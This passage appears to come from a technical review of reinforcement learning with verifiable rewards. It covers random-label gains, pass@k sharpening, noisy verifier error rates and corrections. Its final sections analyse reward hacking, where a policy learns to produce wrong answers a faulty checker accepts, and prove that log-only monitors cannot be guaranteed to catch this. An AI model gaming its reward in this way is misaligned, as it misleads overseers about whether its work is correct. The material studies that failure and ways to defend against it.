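For mathematics, Setlur and colleagues used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with long responses required too much compute, so they used *best-of-N*, in which the base model writes N responses and a trained verifier picks one. The imitator learned from traces that joined several wrong solutions to a correct one, so that it would try again after a mistake. On MATH, with 16,384 training examples, best-of-N used test-time tokens about eight times as efficiently as imitation. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it used training data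 about six times as efficiently. Imitation again did better on problems with low heterogeneity.

They also compared best-of-N with S1, a model trained to imitate reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Thinking. At equal token budgets, choosing among short responses gave higher accuracy than letting S1 reason for longer. The short responses were 512 tokens on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and 1,024 tokens on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and needs the verifier every time the model is used. The Llama and S1 results therefore support using a verifier, but they don't show that a policy trained on labels beats one trained on solutions.

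### When checking is easier than generating

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, gives a different reason why training on a model's own samples might help. It mostly concerns preference training that first fits a reward model to judges' choices. The reward model can't contain more information than those choices, and sampling new responses adds none. The paper proves that if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, and optimization is perfect, training with a reward model produces the same policy as training directly on the choices.

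In practice, it helped to train a reward model first and use it to label the policy's own responses. The experiments used a summarization task and DPO's loss throughout, so that only the training responses differed. Offline DPO learned from the original pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and the worst. The win rate against human summaries was 49.7% offline and 56.1% online with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 54.9% and 60.8% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

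The proposed explanation is a *generation-verification gap*, where a good checker is simpler than a good generator. Checking that two numbers multiply to 8,633 takes one multiplication, while finding them takes a search. Simple rules need less data to learn, so the reward model can be accurate when a directly trained policy is not. Reinforcement learning is then limited to policies that are optimal for some simple checker, a much smaller set than all policies.

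Both accounts recommend learning to check first and then improving the policy, but they explain the advantage differently. Setlur and colleagues give their second learner information that the imitator never sees, and they explicitly do not assume that checking is easier. In the preference experiments, both methods start from the same judgements, so the advantage has to come from how the learner uses them. Ordinary RLVR with an answer checker is closer to Setlur and colleagues' setting in this respect, because every label supplies new information. The checker also doesn't have to be learned from data.

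### Large gains from random labels

If labels help because they contain information about correctness, random labels should not help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | The correct answer | 29.1 |
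| Majority vote | The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random labels | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random labels produced about three quarters of the gain from true labels. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if most of the randomly rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. The correctness of the rewarded responses therefore doesn't explain the gain by itself.

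The effect largely disappeared with other models and on a newer test. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random labels, and OLMo2 made significant gains only with true labels. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the true labels changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and true labels did clearly better.

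Much of Qwen's gain came from writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its responses already contained code, although it couldn't run any of it. Those responses were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random labels raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Before training, telling Qwen to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, while the same instruction lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points.

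With true labels, the share of responses with code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Because this long-run effect was different, subtracting 21.4 from 29.1 doesn't isolate what the information in the labels contributed.

### Three explanations

In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random labels to clipping, GRPO's rule of ignoring updates that would move a token's probability further once it has changed by 20%. Random labels raise and lower the probability equally often, so the updates cancel within these limits. Beyond them, only updates back towards the old probability count. A token with an old probability of 0.9 can never exceed the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is 1.08, but it can fall below the lower limit and be moved back up. Clipping therefore favours tokens that were already likely,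 such as the start of a Python solution. Runs without clipping did not reproduce the steady rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps, although they sometimes improved by chance with other random seeds.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains from random labels to *contamination*, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's rate was 0% on a benchmark released after the model. If so, random labels might help the model recall memorised answers.

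To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement, while random ones gave unstable and marginal gains at best. The accurate reward scored closeness to the answer from 0 to 1, because the answers' long decimals made exact matches too rare for 0/1 labels. So this test differed from MATH-500 in difficulty and reward as well as novelty.

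Some of the measured gain may also reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much worse with the official chat template than without it, and that most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it up to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined *Spurious Rewards* among other papers, argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from prompting with a few examples.

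Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that the model's strength relative to the training problems is what matters. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, and accuracy often rose in runs without clipping. Those runs are better evidence than their calculation that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. The calculation is weak evidence because with random labels the ordinary part averages to zero, so a small correction that always points the same way can have more effect.

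Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random labels and no clipping, before the training became unstable. They note that the Llama model's base model and teacher both show contamination on this benchmark, so the result doesn't rule out memorization. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less despite possible contamination, which suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce large gains.

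Their theory doesn't explain why accuracy rises. They calculate how much total advantage correct responses lose, on average, when random labels replace true ones. Before dividing by the standard deviation, this loss is m(G − m)/G for m correct responses in a group of G. In a group of 16, it is 4 with 8 correct responses and 1.75 with 14, so the loss is smaller for strong models. But it also equals the total advantage that true labels would have given the correct responses, so random labels leave them with an average advantage of 0, whatever the model's strength.

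Wu and colleagues' results on uncontaminated arithmetic problems don't show whether contamination or the model's strength explains the gains, because a model that is weak at long calculations should not improve under either explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the starting model matters. When two versions of OLMo-2 were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, one changed more than the other. When the prompts were strings of random tokens, the results also depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Because these prompts contained no questions, memorised training questions can't explain the pattern.

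Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism an open question. In their survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Gains on Qwen and older benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that a reward contains useful information, unless the study includes random labels as a control.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even accurate labels might only make a model more consistent at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) defines *sharpening* as a rise in pass@1 while pass@k at large k barely changes or falls, and *expansion* as a rise in both. A widely cited 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found sharpening. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers as a reason that the policy has no success to reinforce when every sampled response to a problem fails, and argues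 that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this.

Results from late 2026 are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can do, which is a strong claim to base on this result. The pass@64 values would match 20 and 19 solved problems out of 30, a difference of one problem.

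*Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts gains and losses problem by problem. GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. Some of this turnover is probably due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has about a 54% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so two tests of the same untrained model would give different results for that problem about half of the time.

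In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through training on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening because the base model could already solve nearly every problem. By the definition above, the rise in pass@256 is expansion, and it represents a 44% drop in the share of problems unsolved after 256 tries. Their other evidence is more persuasive. Simple classifiers reading the model's internal activations detected planted reasoning errors about equally well at all 13 checkpoints, so training did not noticeably improve how the model represents mistakes.

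A model can also gain new abilities while its pass@k falls. Raising the success rate on one problem from 25% to 50% leaves its pass@256 near 100%, but a drop from 1% to 0.1% on another lowers its pass@256 from 92% to 23%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the usual decline to continued training on problems the model already solves. When the updates used only problems with no correct response in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. The model may still be able to solve such problems, since with a 5% success rate it would fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. The paper also reports that standard training solved some problems on which the base model had failed 256 times. This is weaker evidence, because the base model might have solved some of them in another 256 attempts.

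The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on whether the model has already copied solutions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning sharpened models that had first imitated correct solutions to the same questions. When it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The proposed explanation is that a model without solutions to copy has to find its own ways to reason. The result fits that explanation, but pass@32 can also rise on problems the model could already solve occasionally. For example, raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10% raises pass@32 from 28% to 97%.

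## What happens when the verifier errs at random?

The results so far mostly assume that the labels are correct, but verifiers make errors. If the intended reward is for a correct final answer, the *false-positive rate* is the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect response, and the *false-negative rate* is the probability that it rejects a correct one. Errors are *random* if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A model can't learn to cause random errors the way it can learn to use a phrase that fools a judge.

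### How often labels are wrong

Gupta and Joshi give the broadest collection of error rates. They searched three academic databases for work up to September 2026, followed the references of four starting papers, and kept 58 studies that measure, analyse, exploit or reduce errors in an automatic reward. They compare the direction of effects, not their size, because models, budgets and standards of correctness vary so much between studies.

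Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject right ones in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi cite *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers such checkers accepted were right. The checkers recognised 86–93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. Acceptance rates also vary widely with the checker's settings. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin gave four configurations of common checkers the same rewritten but mathematically identical answers, and their acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

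Weak test suites err in the other direction, by passing incorrect programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gave a programming benchmark 80 times as many tests, and the measured pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. Stricter tests can be wrong too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined programs that passed a benchmark's original tests but failed an extended suite, and found that only about half of them were incorrect.

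Judging models usually lean towards accepting. The table's first two rows come from *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025), as Gupta and Joshi report them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured the three reward models and turned their scores into 0/1 labels.

| Verifier | Task | False positives | False negatives |
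|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming) | 53% | 23.3% |

The reward models' error rates may be different during training. El Mansouri and colleagues made wrong responses by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder or easier to spot. Error rates also change with the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak generators but only 17% of those from strong ones.

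The reference answer can be wrong even if the checker works perfectly. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62%). One author proposed each correction and a second checked it.

Audits also use different denominators. In *TinyV* (2025), Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, whereas a false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that are rejected. The share of rejected responses that are correct also depends on how often the policy is right. If a verifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, that share is 7% when the policy is right 25% of the time and 40% when it is right 75% of the time.

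### How errors shrink the difference between right and wrong

The same two rates show what random errors do to training. A right response to the arithmetic prompt now has an average label of 0.8, and a wrong one has an average label of 0.1. Without errors the gap between them would be 1, but here it is 0.7. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Youden's index, J, is the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If the policy's success rate is q, its average label is the false-positive rate plus J × q. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on the policy, so the gradient of the average label is J∇q, which is J times the gradient with an error-free verifier.

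Subtracting the group's mean doesn't change this factor. With q = 0.25, the mean label is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.275. A right response then has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.275 = 0.525, and a wrong one has 0.1 − 0.275 = −0.175. Both are 0.7 times their error-free values of 0.75 and −0.25.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the labels, which errors change as well. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that its average update shrinks by

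J × (standard deviation without errors / standard deviation with errors).

On the arithmetic prompt, errors raise the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.447, so the factor is 0.68, close to J. On a prompt with q = 0.01, errors raise it from 0.10 to 0.31, and the factor is only 0.23. Random errors therefore remove most of the extra weight that GRPO gives hard prompts by dividing by the standard deviation.

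These factors assume unlimited responses per prompt. With eight responses, GRPO never gives the hardest prompts their full weight, so verifier errors reduce that weight by less, and the same calculation leaves 62% of the average update at q = 0.01. But individual updates become much less reliable, because only 7.5% of the responses that the verifier accepts on this prompt are right. The effect of right answers emerges only over many groups.

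### Does noise change the rate or the outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this shrinkage into a prediction about a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, a prompt has one right and one wrong response. With learning rate η and standard deviation σ of the noisy labels, the success rate q changes at a speed of

η × (J/σ) × q²(1 − q)².

J/σ is the difference between the average advantages of right and wrong responses. One factor of q(1 − q) comes from converting advantages into a change in the logit, and the other from converting that change into a change in probability.

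Because every factor except J is positive, the success rate rises towards 100% if J is above 0 and falls towards 0% if J is below 0. If J is 0, the success rate doesn't change on average. Rad and colleagues therefore predict that, as long as J stays positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not the success rate it approaches. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as training with J = 1.

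Their own equations imply a larger slowdown near the end of training. As accuracy approaches 100%, the standard deviation of error-free labels goes to 0, which enlarges the updates. With a false-negative rate of 0.2, the standard deviation stays near 0.4. For large t, the share of wrong responses after t steps is about 4/(ηt)² without label errors and 0.4/(0.7ηt) with them. Reducing that share to 1% takes about 3 times as many steps with label errors, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 29 times as many. With a fixed training budget, this delay is hard to distinguish from a lower final accuracy.

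Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They randomly flipped unit-test results with fixed probabilities and trained for 1,410 steps. The table gives average accuracy on 594 held-out problems over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
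|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction where the theoretical model predicts. The runs stopped after two passes over the data, so they don't show whether the language models trained with noisy labels would eventually reach 20.8%, and Rad and colleagues take no position on this. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large compared with the small gains at J = 0.3. One possible cause is that the training software gave 0 to responses that hit the length limit. If responses got longer as the language model got worse, this would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

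At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their long-run formulas, but those formulas predict faster convergence when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what happened. The equation for the speed of learning explains the result better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.19 in the run with only false negatives and 0.44 in the run with only false positives. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation makes the first run's updates 2.3 times as large, or about 1.25 times with eight responses per prompt.

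A penalty for drifting from a reference policy changes the prediction, because training then settles where the push from the labels balances the penalty. A weaker push therefore leads to lower final accuracy. Without GRPO's division, the best policy's odds of success are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(J/β), where β is the penalty's strength. If the reference policy succeeds 25% of the time and β is 0.2, the best policy succeeds 98% of the time with perfect labels and 92% with J = 0.7, however long training continues. El Mansouri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for GRPO. With β = 0.01, however, both figures would round to 100%, so a weak penalty can't explain a large loss by itself.

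*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tests whether more computation closes the gap, using GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with injected errors and a varying number of responses per prompt. The accuracy gap remained even with many more responses. This is evidence against using extra responses as a remedy, but it is a weak test of the prediction that accuracy eventually recovers. That prediction depends on the number of training steps, whereas more responses make each update less noisy without restoring its average size.

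### Why some studies find noise mild and others find it costly

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed every label for a randomly chosen share of questions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reversed unit-test results on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The table compares their results with those of two studies that report larger losses.

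| Study | Errors | Model | Loss in points against clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All labels reversed for 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 on MATH-500 |
| Plesner and colleagues | All labels reversed for 20% of groups | Qwen3 8B | Under 1 on MBPP |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | False-positive rate 0.1, false-negative rate 0.2 | Five models, 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 1.8 to 12.8 on GSM8K or MATH |
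| Zhu and Kang | Every reference answer wrong | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.0 on MATH-500 |

Lv and colleagues raised accuracy from 5% to 72.02% with the labels for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.85% with clean labels. Most of this rise needs no information about correctness. In another of their experiments, they rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answer, and accuracy peaked at 70.21%. Clean labels added 5.6 points to that figure, and noisy ones added 1.8. The effect of noise also depended on the model. Noise harmed Llama-3.1-8B much more, and according to Gupta and Joshi, that model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed labels.

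Reversing every label in a group is a mild form of noise. Plesner and colleagues show that it multiplies every advantage in the group by −1. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one, so its direction is right on average when p is below 0.5. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, reversal gives each a label of 1, and the group still has no effect on the policy because its labels are equal. If errors occur independently, just one of the eight may get a label of 1 and an advantage of 2.65, and the update then reinforces an arbitrary mistake.

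The experiments fit this explanation, although most settings had only one or two runs. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 with clean labels. With a 10% error rate, it was 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed the labels of whole groups and 0.864 when they reversed those of individual responses. Lv and colleagues had said that errors on individual responses could "only slow convergence". That may be true for Qwen3, which reached its best score at about step 249 of 259, but GLM4 9B peaked at step 59 with such errors and then got worse. Real errors probably fall somewhere between errors on individual responses and errors on whole groups. In a paper that Gupta and Joshi cite, Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between a rule checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though some of that correlation may reflect the prompt's difficulty.

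Plesner and colleagues found that the average loss stayed within one point up to an error rate of 20% and was about two points at 30%, though the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, the best score fell by 8.3 points. Even at 50%, where the test results carry no information, the model improved from 0.487 to 0.599. Plesner and colleagues did not add noise to the penalty for responses without a code block, so the model could still learn the format.

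They also varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to prioritize precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) over recall (the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts). In the current version, they write that their sweep does not establish a general preference for precision. For each group, one random draw determined whether all failures became passes, and another determined whether all passes became failures. If only one of these happens, every label in the group is the same and the group provides no training signal about correctness. If both happen, all the advantages change sign. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a negligible effect of the format penalty. Yet a false-negative rate of 0.5 with a false-positive rate of 0.15 gave a best score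 of 0.860, while the reverse gave 0.886, a 2.6-point difference that shows how much single runs can vary by chance.

El Mansouri and colleagues used the same rates as in the arithmetic example, so J was 0.7 in all five models, but the losses ranged from 1.8 to 12.8 points. J alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the loss. Gupta and Joshi attribute the large losses partly to the training setup, which had a fixed number of passes, a penalty for drifting and no clipping of large updates. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Chance probably contributed too, since Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.8 points at J = 0.7 but only 0.2 at J = 0.3.

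Zhu and Kang studied errors that are not random in the sense used here. They started with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had used as reference answers. After rechecking them, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the examples, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. Training on the remaining 12,769 problems gave about the same accuracy as rewarding any boxed answer. It also lowered pass@k below the untrained model's for every reported k above 1.

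The arithmetic prompt shows why such labels are harmful. Suppose its reference answer is 338, the wrong answer given in Responses 3 and 5. The checker then accepts two of the six wrong responses and rejects both right ones. The false-positive rate for this prompt is 1/3, the false-negative rate is 1, and J is −1/3, so training makes 338 more likely. If the reference were 512, no response would match it, so all eight labels would be 0 and GRPO would get no training signal from the group. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the general point that a wrong reference answer affects training only if the policy can produce responses that match it.

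Training on the same errors repeatedly may increase the harm. Zhu and Kang made three passes over their data, so the model trained on each wrong answer more than once. Lv and colleagues report 150 steps with a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts questions, the model saw about 19,000 of the 57,000 available and had little chance to learn a reversed label for any one of them.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement between the two papers to the type of noise, which is reasonable, but part of it is only in the wording. With half of the reference answers wrong, the best algorithm Zhu and Kang tried scored a little over 3 points below clean training on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points with rewards reversed on 40% of questions and called their model robust. Zhu and Kang's headline loss of 9 points comes from training with no correct reference answers. Their database experiment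 is more relevant to practice because its errors were unintentional human mistakes. Across five base models, training on the original 600 examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a trainer can try to undo their effect. The *backward* correction, which Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both use, replaces each label with

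(label − false-positive rate) / J.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the correction changes a label of 1 to 1.286 and a label of 0 to −0.143. A right response then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, as they would without errors. The correction requires knowing both rates. It also adds more noise as J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, shrinks, because the corrected values are 1/J apart. At J = 0.1, they differ by 10 instead of 1, so single updates become erratic even though they are right on average.

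The correction subtracts one constant from every label and divides the result by another. Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it computes advantages by subtracting the mean label and dividing by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free labels would have. For Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, they use the corrected labels directly.

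With Dr. GRPO, the correction only rescales the advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for all prompts, so every corrected advantage is the ordinary one divided by J. At J = 0.7, this has the same effect as a 43% higher learning rate and a 30% weaker penalty for drifting. The correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.84% to 71.04%, above the 65.69% it reached with perfect labels. A better balance between the labels and the penalty could explain why this beats noise-free training, which removing noise alone can't. Separate rates for each prompt would also restore the prompts' relative weights, but El Mansouri and colleagues leave this to future work.

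El Mansouri and colleagues' GRPO experiments include an accidental test of how much results vary. One version corrects the labels but still divides by their standard deviation, so by the paper's own algebra its advantages are the same as those of uncorrected GRPO. With one reward model, it scored 72.82%, compared with 76.47% for uncorrected GRPO. The researchers interpret the drop as support for their theory, but when the advantages are identical, results can differ only through chance or implementation details. The full method's gains over GRPO with the two reward models, 2.7 and 2.8 points, are smaller than this 3.65-point difference.

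The *forward* correction needs only the false-negative rate. It reweights the responses so that the average update has the direction of the error-free update, but not its size. For a false-negative rate of 0.2, the weights are 0.2 for accepted responses and −0.8 for rejected ones. A right response then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With a false-positive rate of 0.1, a wrong response averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Lowering only the probabilities of wrong responses has the same average effect as raising only those of right ones, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

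Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the responses that the rules rejected. They report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi report gains with real verifiers of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

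Both methods assume that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether a response is right. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes and found that it did no better than plain GRPO. An average error rate doesn't show which questions have a wrong reference answer. For the arithmetic prompt with the reference 338, a correction would need that prompt's own error rates, and anyone who knew those rates would already know that 338 was wrong.

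Correcting the labels avoids this problem. Zhu and Kang did so by hand for the database questions. Xu and colleagues' TinyV uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that a rule checker rejects, in case they are right. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%, but Xu and colleagues did not report how often the second model accepts wrong answers.

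## What happens when a model can learn to produce the verifier's errors?

The corrections for noisy labels assume that errors fall on wrong responses at random. But many real errors depend on a feature of the response, such as its format, length or wording, and training can change how often the model produces that feature. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive *exploitable* if the model can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the average label rises while the intended reward, here a correct answer, stalls or falls.

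Suppose a faulty checker accepts any answer that ends in 8, the last digit of the correct answer, 328. It accepts six of the eight responses to the arithmetic prompt, including four wrong ones (318, 338, 338 and 378), and rejects 85 and −972. The policy's responses are then 25% correct, 50% wrongly accepted and 25% rejected.

To keep the calculation simple, this example uses a policy with three logits, one for each group. Correct and wrongly accepted responses get the same label, so the average update raises both their logits, each in proportion to its group's probability. The table shows the policy over many small updates.

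| Correct | Wrongly accepted | Rejected | Accepted in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 26% | 59% | 15% | 85% |
| 24% | 68% | 8% | 92% |
| 21% | 75% | 4% | 96% |
| 17% | 81% | 2% | 98% |

Correct responses become slightly more likely at first, because training shifts probability from rejected responses to both accepted groups, the correct and the wrongly accepted. Once few responses are rejected, the larger accepted group grows and the smaller one shrinks. The average label rises throughout, so it doesn't show when correct responses start to decline. The wrong answers become dominant only because they were more common at the start. If 50% of responses had been correct and 25% wrongly accepted, the same faulty checker would eventually have trained the model to be right almost every time.

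### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the general conditions. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response and that training follows the exact gradient of the average label. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). It falls while the average label rises whenever

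p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

Between the second and third rows of the table, p rises from 85% to 92%, but the correct share of accepted responses drops from 30% to 26%, and the product of the two drops from 26% to 24%.

Whether q grows depends on how the three groups share parameters. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows exactly when

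(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term, *leakage*, is positive if a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It grows with q because wrong responses contribute more to the update when they make up a larger share of the responses the verifier accepts.

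In the three-logit example, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the errors' share grows when q is above one half, and q starts at two thirds. In a language model, the groups share nearly all their parameters, and leakage can be positive or negative. If it is positive, the errors' share grows even when errors are rare. The condition applies only to the current policy, because the gradients change as training continues.

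### Why the labels don't reveal the errors

Two training runs can use the same prompts, checker and random numbers but have different goals. In the first, the designer wants any answer ending in 8, while in the second, the designer wants 328. Every label and update is the same, so the training logs are identical, although only the second run contains reward hacking. A monitor that uses only the logs must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither.

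Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that no such monitor is guaranteed to detect accepted errors or identify which accepted responses are wrong. A similar argument rules out a guaranteed fix. Swapping the correct and wrongly accepted responses would leave the logs unchanged, so an update that removed errors before the swap would remove correct responses after it.

The theorem of Moya and colleagues excludes guarantees only when they are based entirely on what the verifier and the policy supply, including guarantees from regularization. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the alternatives. For example, the logs include the responses, so a reader who can multiply can see that 338 is wrong.

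A penalty for drifting from a reference policy does not stop a model from producing wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result that the best policy under such a penalty keeps the reference policy's probability ratios between equally rewarded responses. For the arithmetic prompt, wrongly accepted answers would stay twice as common as correct ones, so at most 33% of responses could be correct, however weak the penalty. That is better than the 17% in the last row of the table.

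### Correcting the update with audits

An *audit* reveals whether one accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the gradient of the probability of wrongly accepted responses. They remove the part of this gradient that would change the acceptance rate, then subtract λ times the rest from the ordinary update. The acceptance rate still grows as fast as it would under the ordinary update, so any probability that wrongly accepted responses lose goes to correct ones.

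These are the rates of change at the start of the three-logit example:

| | Ordinary update | With audits, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.008 | +0.061 |
| Wrongly accepted | +0.047 | −0.007 |
| Accepted in all | +0.055 | +0.055 |

If the correction is too weak, with λ below 0.875, wrongly accepted responses would still become more common, though more slowly. The theorem also assumes that the audits cover every wrongly accepted response that the policy produces. A smaller sample can work if its gradient points in a similar direction.

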